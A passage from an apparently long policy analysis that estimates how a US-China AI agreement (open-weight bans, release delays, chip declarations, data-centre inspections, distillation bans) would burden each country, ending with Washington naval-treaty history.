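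Publishing also brings wider use, which may lead to licence fees, future customers and improvements by outside developers. Suppose this wider use is worth $20 to either developer.

| | Chips for 100 units | Chips for 30 units |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue if closed | $100 | $30 |
| Revenue if published | $60 | $30 |
| Value of wider use if published | $20 | $20 |
| Better choice | Closed | Published |
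| Burden of a ban | $0 | $20 |

Both developers have the same model and face the same open-weight ban, but only the one short of chips loses anything. American export controls therefore make the ban a greater burden on China, as does November's tightening of the rules on renting computing power abroad.

The example assumes the price stays at $1, but competing hosts would probably push it down. At 70 cents, the second developer would earn $21 from its own service plus $20 from wider use. That is still more than the $30 it would earn as a closed developer, but the burden of a ban falls to $11.

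Moonshot's experience fits the example. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions within days of launching Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it could not serve everyone who wanted one. A closed company in that position would have to turn customers away, but because Kimi's weights are public, those customers can still use it through another host.

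Distrust of Chinese services abroad also gives Chinese developers a reason to release open weights. Chinese law can require companies to cooperate with state intelligence, which makes foreign banks and governments reluctant to send them data. Taboga notes that Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government systems in February 2025 and that the Czech government adopted a similar restriction that July. A customer who runs the weights on its own servers sends nothing to the Chinese developer. The model itself could still have hidden flaws, but a sale or partnership becomes possible where a hosted service would have no chance. Open weights also appeal to customers who fear sudden shutdowns of American models, because nobody can switch off a model that they run themselves (Fortune, 2026).

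Outside developers also improve published models without pay from the laboratory. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, compared 189 official American and Chinese releases with 1,792 versions that outsiders had adapted from open models. In every size class, the best adapted versions repeatedly matched or beat the official ones on standard tests. The advantage was largest for small models and shrank as models grew, so a ban on only the most capable models would lose less of this unpaid work than a general ban.

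### Do chip controls push developers towards open models?

Jin and colleagues also tested whether American restrictions increase Chinese interest in open AI. They counted "forks" on the code-sharing site GitHub, which are copies of a software project that developers make to use or change it. The counts covered the weeks around four policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022 and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. Forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week in the group associated with China, compared with 0.012 in the American group.

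The difference is striking, but the researchers had to infer each developer's country from the time of day because GitHub's records did not show it. They assigned forks made in hours 0 to 17 to China and later ones to the United States, so China's group covers 18 of the 24 hours. If the hours are in universal time, GitHub's standard, those 18 include the whole European working day and the morning on the American east coast. If forks were spread evenly over the day, a uniform increase would look three times as large in China's group as in the American one. The measured increase is twelve times as large, so the unequal split of hours may not fully explain it, but forks are not spread evenly and the true difference could be much smaller.

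Other events may also have raised the count. For example, DeepSeek released its V3 model less than four weeks after the December 2024 controls. Jin and colleagues compare language-model projects with other software, which helps to remove general swings in GitHub activity but would not remove a surge of interest caused by a new model. They describe their result as an association, and it shows no more than that. It also concerns developers who copy open projects, including American ones, and not the laboratories that would have to stop publishing. At most, it suggests that demand for open models grows when access to chips becomes less certain.

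Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, approach the laboratory's choice with game theory. One company builds a general model and decides how open to make it, and another adapts it for a particular use. The first company's payoff is:

payoff = (εω + δ(1 − ω))α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω) − p

Openness, ω, runs from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open). The model's performance is α₀ at release and α₁ after the other company has adapted it. The developer gains ε in reputation per unit of performance if the model is open, and a share δ of the revenue if it is closed. The last two terms are the cost of hosting the model, set by c, and a penalty p for falling short of a required level of openness.

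The hosting cost, c, is the term that matters for China. A closed developer pays all of it, while a fully open developer leaves it to users. If performance is 1, δ is 0.5 and there is no penalty, a closed developer's payoff falls from 0.49 to 0.20 as c rises from 0.01 to 0.3. Scarce chips have the same effect as a high c, so they make selling access less attractive.

Qiu and colleagues find that developers generally prefer to close their models as performance improves, because a strong model earns subscriptions without outside help. By that logic, Chinese laboratories may lose interest in publishing their weights as they approach the frontier, and they would then lose less from a ban. Moonshot has so far kept publishing, perhaps because it is short of chips. The paper's model is useful for working out which facts to collect, such as hosting costs, but not for estimating the loss from a ban,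 because it includes no rival laboratories or countries and studies penalties for being too closed, not for being open.

### How the laboratories earn money

Moonshot publishes the weights of its best model for free, but it still has revenue to lose. It sells subscriptions and access to Kimi, and had annual recurring revenue of about $300 million in June 2026, according to Taboga. It priced Kimi K3 at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, roughly half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but well above the price of several weaker models. Moonshot's licence also lets it negotiate a fee from large hosting services. Lambert notes that hardly anyone has tested such terms in court, so it is hard to say how much those fees are worth.

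Alibaba, Amazon and Nvidia can give away model weights because they make money from other products. Alibaba and Amazon rent out computing power, and Nvidia sells chips, so each benefits when more people run models. A ban on publishing weights would remove some of this demand, but these companies would keep their main businesses, whereas Moonshot has no comparable business to fall back on.

Share prices give some support to this distinction. Taboga compared the market's reaction to two Chinese releases. When DeepSeek's R1 appeared in January 2025, Nvidia fell 17 percent, as investors wondered whether AI would need fewer chips than they had thought. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, Nvidia fell less than 5 percent, but two of Moonshot's Chinese rivals fell much further. Z.ai, which trades as Zhipu AI, lost 35 percent and MiniMax lost 17 percent. Alibaba fell less than 1 percent.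 Taboga suggests that K3 threatened companies that sell similar models but lack a large cloud business or customer base.

If that is right, a restriction would help some Chinese developers and hurt others, so it is misleading to speak of a single "Chinese burden". For example, a ban that stopped Moonshot from publishing K3 might have helped Z.ai. But the evidence is weak, because both periods fell in an earnings season, and the second also coincided with a general fall in chip shares and a flare-up of the war between the United States and Iran. Moonshot had also promised but not yet released K3's weights when it launched the model, so investors may have been reacting to a strong new competitor and not to its openness.

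### Where a capability threshold would fall

If the United States and China had agreed to ban publishing the weights of any model that scores at least 330 on the Progress Index, the ban would have covered Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 337, but not Ergo, which scores 323. Claude Fable 5.2 scores far above the threshold, but Anthropic would have lost nothing because it keeps the model's weights private.

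| Threshold | Chinese open models caught | American open models caught |
|---|---|---|
| 340 | None | None |
| 330 | At least one, Kimi K3.1 Pro | None |
| 320 | At least one, Kimi K3.1 Pro | At least one, Ergo |

So a difference of ten points determines whether the ban binds both countries or only China. A threshold of 330 would also leave Amazon with the strongest open model that anyone could legally have published, unless Moonshot released a weaker version of its own. A compute cap set between the largest American and Chinese training runs would have the opposite effect, binding only the United States. A ban's threshold deserves the same suspicion as such a cap if it falls between the two countries' best open models without a safety reason.

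The four-fifths rule gives an equally fragile result. Adding Amazon to the eight leading laboratories from the comparison of compute thresholds makes five American developers and four Chinese ones. At 330, the ban stops none of the American developers and at least one of the Chinese ones. The share left unrestricted is 100 percent for the United States and at most 75 percent for China, so the ban fails the four-fifths test. At 320, the ban also stops Amazon. If Moonshot is the only Chinese developer stopped, the shares are 80 and 75 percent, and the ban passes easily with a ratio of 94 percent.

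A lower threshold would catch more models on both sides. Lambert gives approximate scores on a different Artificial Analysis index. Kimi K3.1 Pro is in the low 40s, Ergo is at about 38, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small are both around the low 30s. Among these four models, a threshold of 40 catches only Kimi, 35 catches one from each country, and 30 probably catches two from each. An equal count would not mean an equal burden, because Amazon and Moonshot depend on publishing to different degrees.

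If American open models stay as far behind Chinese ones as they are now, they will cross a fixed threshold about three months later. The ban would therefore bind only China for much less time than the 17 months for which a compute cap might bind only the United States. Once both countries' models have crossed the threshold, the ban binds open developers in both while closed models keep improving. The closed frontier has gained about 30 points in the past three months. At that pace, a threshold fixed at 330 would leave open models more than 150 points behind within a year, and most of the leading closed developers are American.

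### Delays, tests and liability

A milder rule would let a developer publish a model's weights only after closed models had offered the same capability for a set period, which would give defenders time to prepare. Negotiators can use Raschka's lags to calculate how long this rule would have delayed the release of some past models.

| Model | Country | Lag behind closed models at release | Extra wait under a 90-day rule | Extra wait under a 180-day rule |
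|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | US | 71 days | 19 days | 109 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | China | 130 days | 0 | 50 days |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | China | 95 days | 0 | 85 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026) | China | 64 days | 26 days | 116 days |
| Amazon Ergo (2026) | US | 175 days | 0 | 5 days |

The rule most restricts whichever developer publishes closest to the frontier, which is now Moonshot but was Meta in 2024. Under the 180-day rule, Moonshot would have had to wait another 116 days, until 28 February 2027, to publish K3.1 Pro. That delay is longer than the 111 days between the launch of K3 and the release of K3.1 Pro's weights, so an open model could be out of date before anyone was allowed to download it. A 90-day rule would have delayed the release by less than a month.

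A delay counted from each developer's own launch would treat the two countries more evenly, because every developer would wait the same number of days, however close its model was to the frontier. The delay would still do more harm to a company that cannot serve its customers in the meantime.

Mandatory testing before release can burden developers unequally, because both the cost of the test relative to revenue and the chance of failing it can differ. A $5 million test would cost Moonshot 1.7 percent of its annual recurring revenue, but the sum would be trivial for Amazon. Open models may also fail more often. A closed developer can ask the examiner to test its whole service, including filters and account checks, but users can strip such safeguards from a downloaded model, so the examiner would have to test an open model's weights without them. Whether the greater risk of misuse justifies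 that stricter test is a separate question from how large the burden is. To measure the burden, negotiators need to know how many planned models would fail and how long the queue for testing would be. They also need to settle who runs the tests, because Chinese and American laboratories would each be reluctant to give their unreleased weights to the other country's agency.

Liability would make developers pay for harm that others do with their models. On paper, the risk is greatest for open developers, who can neither monitor how people use their weights nor withdraw them. Unless each country enforced the other's judgments, the rule could burden American publishers more than Chinese laboratories, even though the latter would seem to carry most of the risk. An American victim could sue Amazon or Nvidia far more easily than a Chinese start-up with no American assets. Liability might also push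 American hosting companies to drop Chinese models, if the hosts became the easiest defendants to reach.

| Design | Whom it burdens more at present | What could reverse the result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban above a threshold | China, if the threshold lies just below its best open model | A lead for American open models |
| Delay measured from closed models | China | An American developer publishing closer to the frontier |
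| Equal delay after launch | China, but less so | More chips for Chinese hosting |
| Mandatory testing | Small developers and open publishers, so probably China | Subsidised tests |
| Developer liability | Unclear | Enforcement of judgments across borders |

### What Americans would lose

The burden on a country includes what its users lose, and many American companies build on Chinese models. Senator Cotton's office cites an Airbnb customer-service chatbot that runs on Qwen and a Cursor coding agent based on Kimi. Hugging Face's summer report, as summarised by 华尔街见闻, found that most American open models above 100 billion parameters released from January to July were adaptations of Chinese ones, though some of these were only conversions to another format or chip.

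American companies have objected strongly to restrictions. On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published a letter opposing a ban, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), which had more than 270 signatories by 3 August. They admitted that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argued that open models let start-ups build products without paying for the most advanced closed models, keep customers from being locked into one supplier, and help defenders find weaknesses in software.

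The signatories have commercial interests too. None of the first 25 sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Chip makers also sell more when there are more models to run, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out. But Google and OpenAI signed later, even though they sell closed models that compete with open ones. Anthropic, the most prominent critic of open weights at the frontier, has not signed. The letter concerns American policy and doesn't mention China, so it is evidence that American firms value open models in general, but it doesn't estimate how much they would lose under a treaty.

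Nearly 200 start-ups wrote to the Trump administration asking for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban on downloading Chinese weights, The Next Web reports. One founder, Suhail Doshi of Particle, predicted that hundreds of companies would collapse immediately, according to The Standard's *Nearly 200 US startups urge Trump administration*. That prediction is probably too strong for a shared ban on new releases, because companies could keep using the weights they already have and would lose only later, better models. They could also pay for closed models. Taboga cites a developer who estimated that an hour's coding help cost about $10 with a top American model and under 50 cents with DeepSeek.

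If a ban spared the weaker American open models, American users would not depend entirely on closed ones. Lambert and Brand found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had 17 to 20 times as many downloads as is normal for models of their size and age. Two Chinese models, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7, had fewer than normal. American open models can evidently attract users when they are good enough, so a ban that caught only Chinese models would give American developers a chance to gain users.

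### Could Chinese developers sell access instead?

The larger Chinese companies could most easily keep their top models closed. Alibaba has its own cloud service and has already kept some of its best models closed. If a ban made it return to that policy, it would lose the outside developers who adapt its top models, but it could still publish small Qwen models below the threshold.

Moonshot would find the change harder because it lacks chips and some foreign customers would not trust its service. If the rule prohibited only public release, it might do better by supplying its weights privately to foreign cloud companies. In the invented example, outside hosts served the 70 units that the developer could not. If those hosts paid the developer a fifth of the revenue, it would earn $14. The ban would then cost it $6 instead of the full $20 it had gained from wider use. Private supply depends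 on finding hosts that both governments would accept and on keeping the weights from leaking.

Negotiators could estimate these losses much better with the laboratories' own figures on how many customers they turn away for lack of chips, how much of their models' use takes place on other companies' servers, and what they earn from that use. They should also ask which models each laboratory plans to publish over the next year, since Beijing might stop some of those releases itself. Public data show that a ban just below today's best open model would bind China first, but they don't show that China as a whole would lose more than the United States, because nobody has yet put a value on what American users would give up.

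## Measuring the burden of chip declarations, inspections and distillation bans

Two governments that agreed on a compute cap would also have to agree on how to check it. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include a register of chip locations and seven include on-site inspectors. These duties also have unequal effects, which can add to the cap's imbalance or offset part of it. American officials have complained about distillation so often in 2026 that they may well ask for a ban on it in the same negotiation, although checking a cap doesn't require one.

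### Declaring every AI chip

A declaration would state how many AI chips a country has and their types, locations and owners. Scher and colleagues would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would apply to universities and small companies as well as cloud providers.

A declaration is burdensome mainly because it gives the other government information, and the paperwork is a minor burden by comparison. Negotiators can therefore measure the burden by asking what that government would learn and what it could do with the information.

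Washington would learn how China obtained many of its best chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate draws on two methods. The first adds up the chips that indictments and news reports described as diverted or missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gives a median of 530,000. The second estimates sales on the Chinese grey market from the number of sellers and the amount each might sell, which gives a median of 700,000.

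Known cases account for 300,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself, so that legal stock is about 1.2 million. Smuggled chips are then 35 percent of China's total at the median, with an interval of 19 to 57 percent. The interval is so wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a lower median of 452,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, but the two estimates are not independent because both use the same earlier study of smuggling in 2024. Epoch AI reports separate evidence from trade records, in which China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

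A list of serial numbers could help American investigators trace smuggled chips back to their first buyers. Even a single total would indicate how many chips China had obtained by other means than legal purchases and domestic production. ChinaTalk estimates that China has bought about 460,000 H100-equivalents legally and made about 904,000. If Beijing declared 1.8 million on its territory, Washington could subtract both figures and conclude that about 440,000 had come from somewhere else. That result would be rough, because the estimate of Chinese production could be off by several hundred thousand.

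If a declaration exposed smuggling routes and led to their closure, China would lose future chips too. Epoch AI's median estimate for chips smuggled in 2025 alone is 480,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of what it expects Huawei to make in 2026. That figure probably overstates the loss, since American prosecutors have already disrupted several large smuggling operations and Chinese companies can now buy some advanced chips under licence. The loss includes only chips that would still have been smuggled without the declaration.

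American negotiators may object that losing an illegal supply of chips is not a burden. Chinese negotiators could answer that selling them is legal inside China and that the controls are American policy, not a shared rule. Either way, the loss belongs in the estimate because China's developers would have less compute. The parties can argue later about whether it deserves sympathy.

The United States has far more chips to declare than China, and most belong to private companies, above all Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. But Beijing would learn fairly little from a list of owners. Koopmanschap and Barten note that researchers using public information have already traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. The researchers could attribute another 1.12 million only to China as a whole, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller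 or unknown owners.

American companies guard the names of their customers more closely. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers how much of their computing power serves companies based in China, and none would answer. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about a million H100-equivalents abroad (range 600,000 to 1.8 million). A declaration that covered users as well as owners would reveal this business to both governments. ChinaTalk thinks Washington would need a new law or regulation even to collect this information for itself.

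A full declaration would therefore probably burden China more, because it could endanger a large source of chips, while American companies would mainly lose some commercial privacy. Both countries' intelligence agencies may know more than the public does. If Washington already knows most of the smuggling routes, a declaration would burden Beijing less than these figures indicate.

### Inspecting data centres

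Inspectors might only count chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave, or they might also check what the chips are doing, which is more intrusive. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe one check in which inspectors rerun part of a declared training run in a data centre that both countries trust. Another method would limit how much data can pass between groups of chips, so that the chips could still run models for users but could not efficiently train a large model together. This method requires access to the building but not to the developer's code.

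The burden depends partly on how each country's chips are spread across sites. According to Epoch AI, the five largest known AI data centres are all American and hold about 4.9 million H100-equivalents. They belong to SpaceX, Oracle, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Huawei's large Horinger campus holds 81,000. If each country could inspect five of the other's sites a year, Chinese inspectors could see all 4.9 million H100-equivalents. American inspectors would see about 400,000, a twelfth as much, even if all five Chinese sites were as large as Horinger.

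If inspectors had to cover the same amount of computing power in each country, the burden would shift to China, which would have to admit them to more sites. One or two American sites hold a million H100-equivalents, but at least 12 sites the size of Horinger would be needed to hold as many.

The available counts of data centres can't show which effect is larger. Hanso (2025), in *More than Meets the AI*, reports that in 2023 China had 14 national supercomputing centres, 60 "intelligent computing" centres and 633 other large data centres, but many of the 633 may have few AI chips or none. Epoch AI's directory includes only large AI facilities, and it lists 37 in the five American states with the most. Comparing China's total of 707 with these 37 would suggest, without justification, that China's burden is 19 times as heavy.

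Private owners in the United States could demand warrants, sue or ask for compensation. Ownership in China is more mixed. Technology companies and state-owned enterprises are leading construction of AI compute centres in more than 30 cities, according to Sinolytics' *China's AI compute centers*. Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) reports that the state also plans a national network of data centres, for which officials projected investment of about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years. Beijing could probably order a state-owned company to admit inspectors more easily than Washington could order Amazon to. But state-owned sites may be more likely to handle government work that Beijing wants to keep secret.

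Inspectors might see trade secrets in both countries, and Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the downsides of their own proposal. American laboratories have more to lose while their models are ahead. China would worry about inspectors seeing Huawei's chips and software or finding undeclared foreign chips. Military use creates a similar problem, since one building can serve both a defence ministry and ordinary customers. An exemption for military sites would favour whichever country keeps more of its computing power in them.

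Some of the computing power is outside both the United States and China. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) recorded the operator's nationality for 775 data centres outside the United States in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*. If inspection duties depended on the operator's nationality, they would apply to Chinese-run sites in Southeast Asia and American-run sites around the world, and the host countries would have to consent.

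Nobody has yet quantified these burdens. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only whether inspections are technically feasible, not their legal, commercial and sovereignty burdens. The two governments could learn a good deal from practice inspections at home, in which each sends its own experts to one of its own sites and then asks what they were able to find out.

Open-weight models require much less on-site inspection, because an agency can download the weights and test the model's capabilities on its own computers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) did not have to visit a Chinese data centre to test a model from Z.ai. NIST rated it the most capable open-weight model yet released for cyber operations, according to a November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China.

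Scher and Thiergart explain that inspectors testing a closed model have to make sure the developer has given them the right model, and both sides have to protect their secrets during the test. So although open models may be more likely to fail a safety test, the test intrudes more on closed developers, most of which are American. A government still can't learn about a developer's unreleased models or current chip use by downloading its open models. It also can't calculate training compute from the weights alone, because they don't show how much data went into training.

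### Banning distillation

To distil a model, a developer gives a strong model (the "teacher") many questions and tasks, records the answers, and trains its own model (the "student") to produce similar answers. The student can learn from good answers instead of finding them by trial and error, which saves compute. Leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about developers who distil a competitor's model without permission.

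In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of violating the company's terms by collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint to Congress about DeepSeek. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the list of accused companies. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They also acknowledged that distillation is a legitimate research technique.

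American law has moved more slowly. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an October proposal under which NIST would help companies counter foreign distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese company on the Entity List over distillation.

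China rejects the accusations. Its commerce ministry called distillation a neutral and common technique, said that American companies had distilled Chinese models too, and accused Washington of double standards, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry threatened countermeasures but also offered to discuss AI risks on equal terms. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) makes a similar argument, noting that researchers at Stanford and Berkeley built early models using outputs from OpenAI's models, and that the American company behind Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

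The Cursor example is weaker than it looks because Cursor's developers started from weights that Moonshot had published for others to adapt, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI forbid competitors to train on their models' answers. A ban on unauthorised distillation would therefore protect developers that keep their models closed and do little for those that publish them. A ban on all training on another company's outputs would also restrict Americans who train on the outputs of Chinese open models.

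How much a ban would cost depends on how much compute distillation saves. A developer's burden can go on the same scale as a compute cap:

burden = log₁₀(compute needed without distillation ÷ compute needed with it)

If distillation cuts the compute a laboratory needs to a third, a ban adds a burden of about 0.5 orders of magnitude of compute. A laboratory with a tenth of its rival's compute is then effectively behind by a factor of 3.3 with distillation and 10 without it. If distillation saves only a third of the compute, the burden is about 0.2 orders of magnitude. The leading laboratory has no stronger model to copy, so it loses nothing from the ban and gains some protection from competitors.

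Epoch AI's tentative estimate of a several-fold saving rests on patchy evidence. In one experiment, developers trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on DeepSeek-R1's answers. It scored 94 percent on a mathematics test, close to R1's 97, but only 62 percent on a difficult science test, where R1 scored 72, so the benefit varies a lot with the subject. The open model Olmo 3 beat comparable models after training on a sixth as much data. Epoch AI treats that saving as an upper limit for distillation because Olmo 3 also used other techniques. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) cites Alibaba's report on Qwen3, which found that distillation took about a tenth of the computing time of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. That figure covers one stage of training and a teacher from Alibaba's own family of models, so it doesn't show what Alibaba gains from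 American ones.

The benefit may also be shrinking. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert argues that distillation mostly helps by giving a model examples to start from in the later stages of training, and that a growing share of performance comes from the reinforcement learning that follows. The American agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect on K3. Both could be right if Moonshot collected the data but gained little from it.

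A distillation ban would hurt some Chinese developers more than others. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that an end to distillation would be a temporary setback, worst for independent laboratories and milder for large technology companies with plenty of their own data. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, thinks that Chinese laboratories could instead hire experts in China to write training examples, though this would be much more expensive. Beren works at Zyphra, a smaller AI developer outside China, and says that Zyphra also distils to avoid that expense, so a ban would put some burden on such companies too.

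A ban on unauthorised distillation would very probably burden China more, but the burden could be anywhere from slight to half an order of magnitude or more. Laboratories could narrow this range by comparing small models trained with and without a competitor's answers. Negotiators should also subtract whatever distillation American companies will prevent without a treaty. Anthropic introduced new safeguards in October, and if these work well, a treaty would add little.

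### If one country complies and the other does not

The estimates so far assume that both countries comply. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China would not. They write that American courts would enforce an AI treaty against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies could ignore it, so the treaty would slow only the United States and help China catch up. They compare this with Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of arms control agreements. They also think meaningful verification is almost impossible, because the same model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign without any change an inspector could see. They propose instead that the United States unilaterally deny China advanced technology.

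A negotiator can include this concern by multiplying each country's burden by the probability that it complies. In the earlier example, a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP placed a burden of 1.7 orders of magnitude on the American laboratory and 0.7 on the Chinese one. If the United States is certain to comply and China has a 50 percent chance of complying, the expected burdens are 1.7 and 0.35, and the difference grows from 1.0 to 1.35. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP placed no burden on the Chinese laboratory, so cheating would not matter until it planned runs above that cap.

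The probability is the hardest part to estimate, and it depends on the rule. A ban on releasing weights would be fairly easy to check, because a laboratory can't secretly publish a model for anyone to download. A hidden training run is much harder to detect, so Dodge and Hochberg's objection applies more strongly to a compute cap. Unauthorised distillation is probably the hardest of the three to prove, because it can resemble ordinary use and the two governments already disagree about what happened.

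Dodge and Hochberg's claim about American courts is too simple, because the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that some treaties have no force in those courts until Congress passes a law to implement them. If Congress did pass such a law, private companies could hardly ignore it, and they would have more freedom than Chinese companies to expose their government's violations. Dodge and Hochberg are right that this difference matters.

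Their historical examples do less to support their case against verification. They write that other countries knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to respond. Inspectors could not have solved that problem, but the example doesn't show that inspections fail to find violations.

The research on verification is more encouraging, though with large reservations. Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments could probably verify many AI agreements, even soon, if they had enough political will and allowed inspectors into data centres. They admit that most of the technical tools need years of development, and suggest physical access as a substitute. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues is designed for countries that don't trust each other, and would let the United States and China each gather evidence independently.

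Dodge and Hochberg's point about legal briefs and phishing is a good objection to rules about how people use a model, but a weaker objection to a limit on training, which inspectors can check by monitoring chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think that chips in monitored facilities and newly made chips are manageable. Existing chips that nobody has declared are the weak point, and smaller stocks are harder to find. An agreement with a lower threshold would therefore be easier to cheat on.

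Unilateral controls have the same weakness. If the estimates of smuggling are roughly right, about a third of China's computing power arrived despite them. Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge that enforcement has gaps and want stricter controls, but those would also depend on knowing where chips go. Washington would have to track them without any right to inspect Chinese sites.

China has its own reasons for distrust. Chinese officials have mostly accused Washington of double standards rather than of breaking treaties, and the Fudan article warns that governments may use security rules to restrain competitors. A Chinese negotiator could add that the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. A lawful withdrawal from an AI agreement would do as much harm as secret cheating to a country that had already given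 up chips or revealed where it got them. Each government may therefore discount the other's promises, and negotiators should show the burdens both with and without that discount to keep guesses about bad faith separate from measurements.

Compliance also depends on how burdensome a declaration is. Beijing has the strongest reason to omit smuggled chips, which are the ones that would worry Washington most under a compute cap. China is less likely to declare all its chips the more severely the United States punishes the suppliers that a declaration exposes.

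## Comparing unlike burdens: what arms control negotiators tried

Suppose both governments accept that a compute cap would cut the largest American training run to a fifth of its planned size, and that a ban on open weights would cost Moonshot a third of its revenue. These losses are in different units, so negotiators can't compare them directly. Converting both into dollars would help them compare the commercial losses, but each government also fears losing military and political advantages, and the two would put very different dollar values on those.

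Arms control negotiators had the same problem with ships, missiles and bombers, and they never found a general unit for measuring military strength. Instead they agreed on ratios, tried a conversion formula, set equal totals, or froze what each country already had.

### A ratio for battleships

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were in an expensive race to build battleships. The American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that they stop building capital ships (the largest warships) for ten years and fix the sizes of their fleets in the ratio 10:10:6. The *Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy, and Japan* (1922), signed that February and printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each.

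Japan had wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage. Its naval planners expected to fight in the western Pacific, close to their own bases, and calculated that they could win there with 70 percent of their opponent's strength, according to the historian Tadashi Nakatani in 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021). American planners had reached much the same conclusion, so they insisted on 60 percent. Under the treaty's limits, the difference was 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest permitted size.

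The delegations also disagreed about how strong each fleet already was. The Japanese put the ratio of British, American and Japanese strength at 147:100:70.5. The Americans counted ships still under construction, which favoured them because they were building so many. Japan's fleet was therefore about 70 percent as strong as the American fleet by the Japanese count and 60 percent by the American count.

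Japan's chief delegate, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, accepted 60 percent and in return obtained limits on Pacific bases. Article XIX barred the three powers from building new bases or fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, including the Philippines and Guam but not Hawaii. An American fleet sent towards Japan would therefore have had to fight far from a well-equipped dockyard, which made the American lead in tonnage less useful in the waters that mattered most to Japan. Washington probably gave up little, because Congress was unlikely to pay for large bases in the western Pacific anyway.

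In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* says that the Japanese government's basic policy was to end the ratio system. Japan wanted a "common upper limit" instead, the same maximum for every navy. In a public statement, reported in Papers Past's *Full Security*, it complained of "our inferior ratio". The American delegate, Davis (1936), rejected the common limit at a conference in London. The American reasoning, given in a government document on ibiblio, was that Japan had a right to equal security, but that the countries differed so much in their needs and vulnerability that equal fleets "would give to Japan naval superiority".

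Each government appealed to a reasonable idea of equality, one based on tonnage and the other on security. The treaty lapsed at the end of 1936. The ratio was only one cause, since Japan had invaded Manchuria in 1931 and disagreed with the other signatories about much more than ships. But because the ratio ranked Japan third, the treaty's Japanese opponents could use it as a grievance for as long as the treaty lasted.

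A ratio for AI chips would probably cause more resentment than Japan's three tons for every five American ones. If it followed the customs-based estimate of where the world's chips are, China would get about one chip for every seven American ones. Compensation in another form, as in Article XIX, seems more promising. If Washington gives up something it values little but Beijing values a great deal, the two don't have to agree on what it is worth.

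Battleships were much easier to ration than chips are. The three main navies kept 50 capital ships between them, and each new one took years to build. The treaty also did little harm to civilians, because they didn't use battleships. Private companies own most AI chips and use them to serve customers. The stock of chips is also growing so fast that a ratio could be badly out of date a year after the parties signed it.

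### The cruiser yardstick

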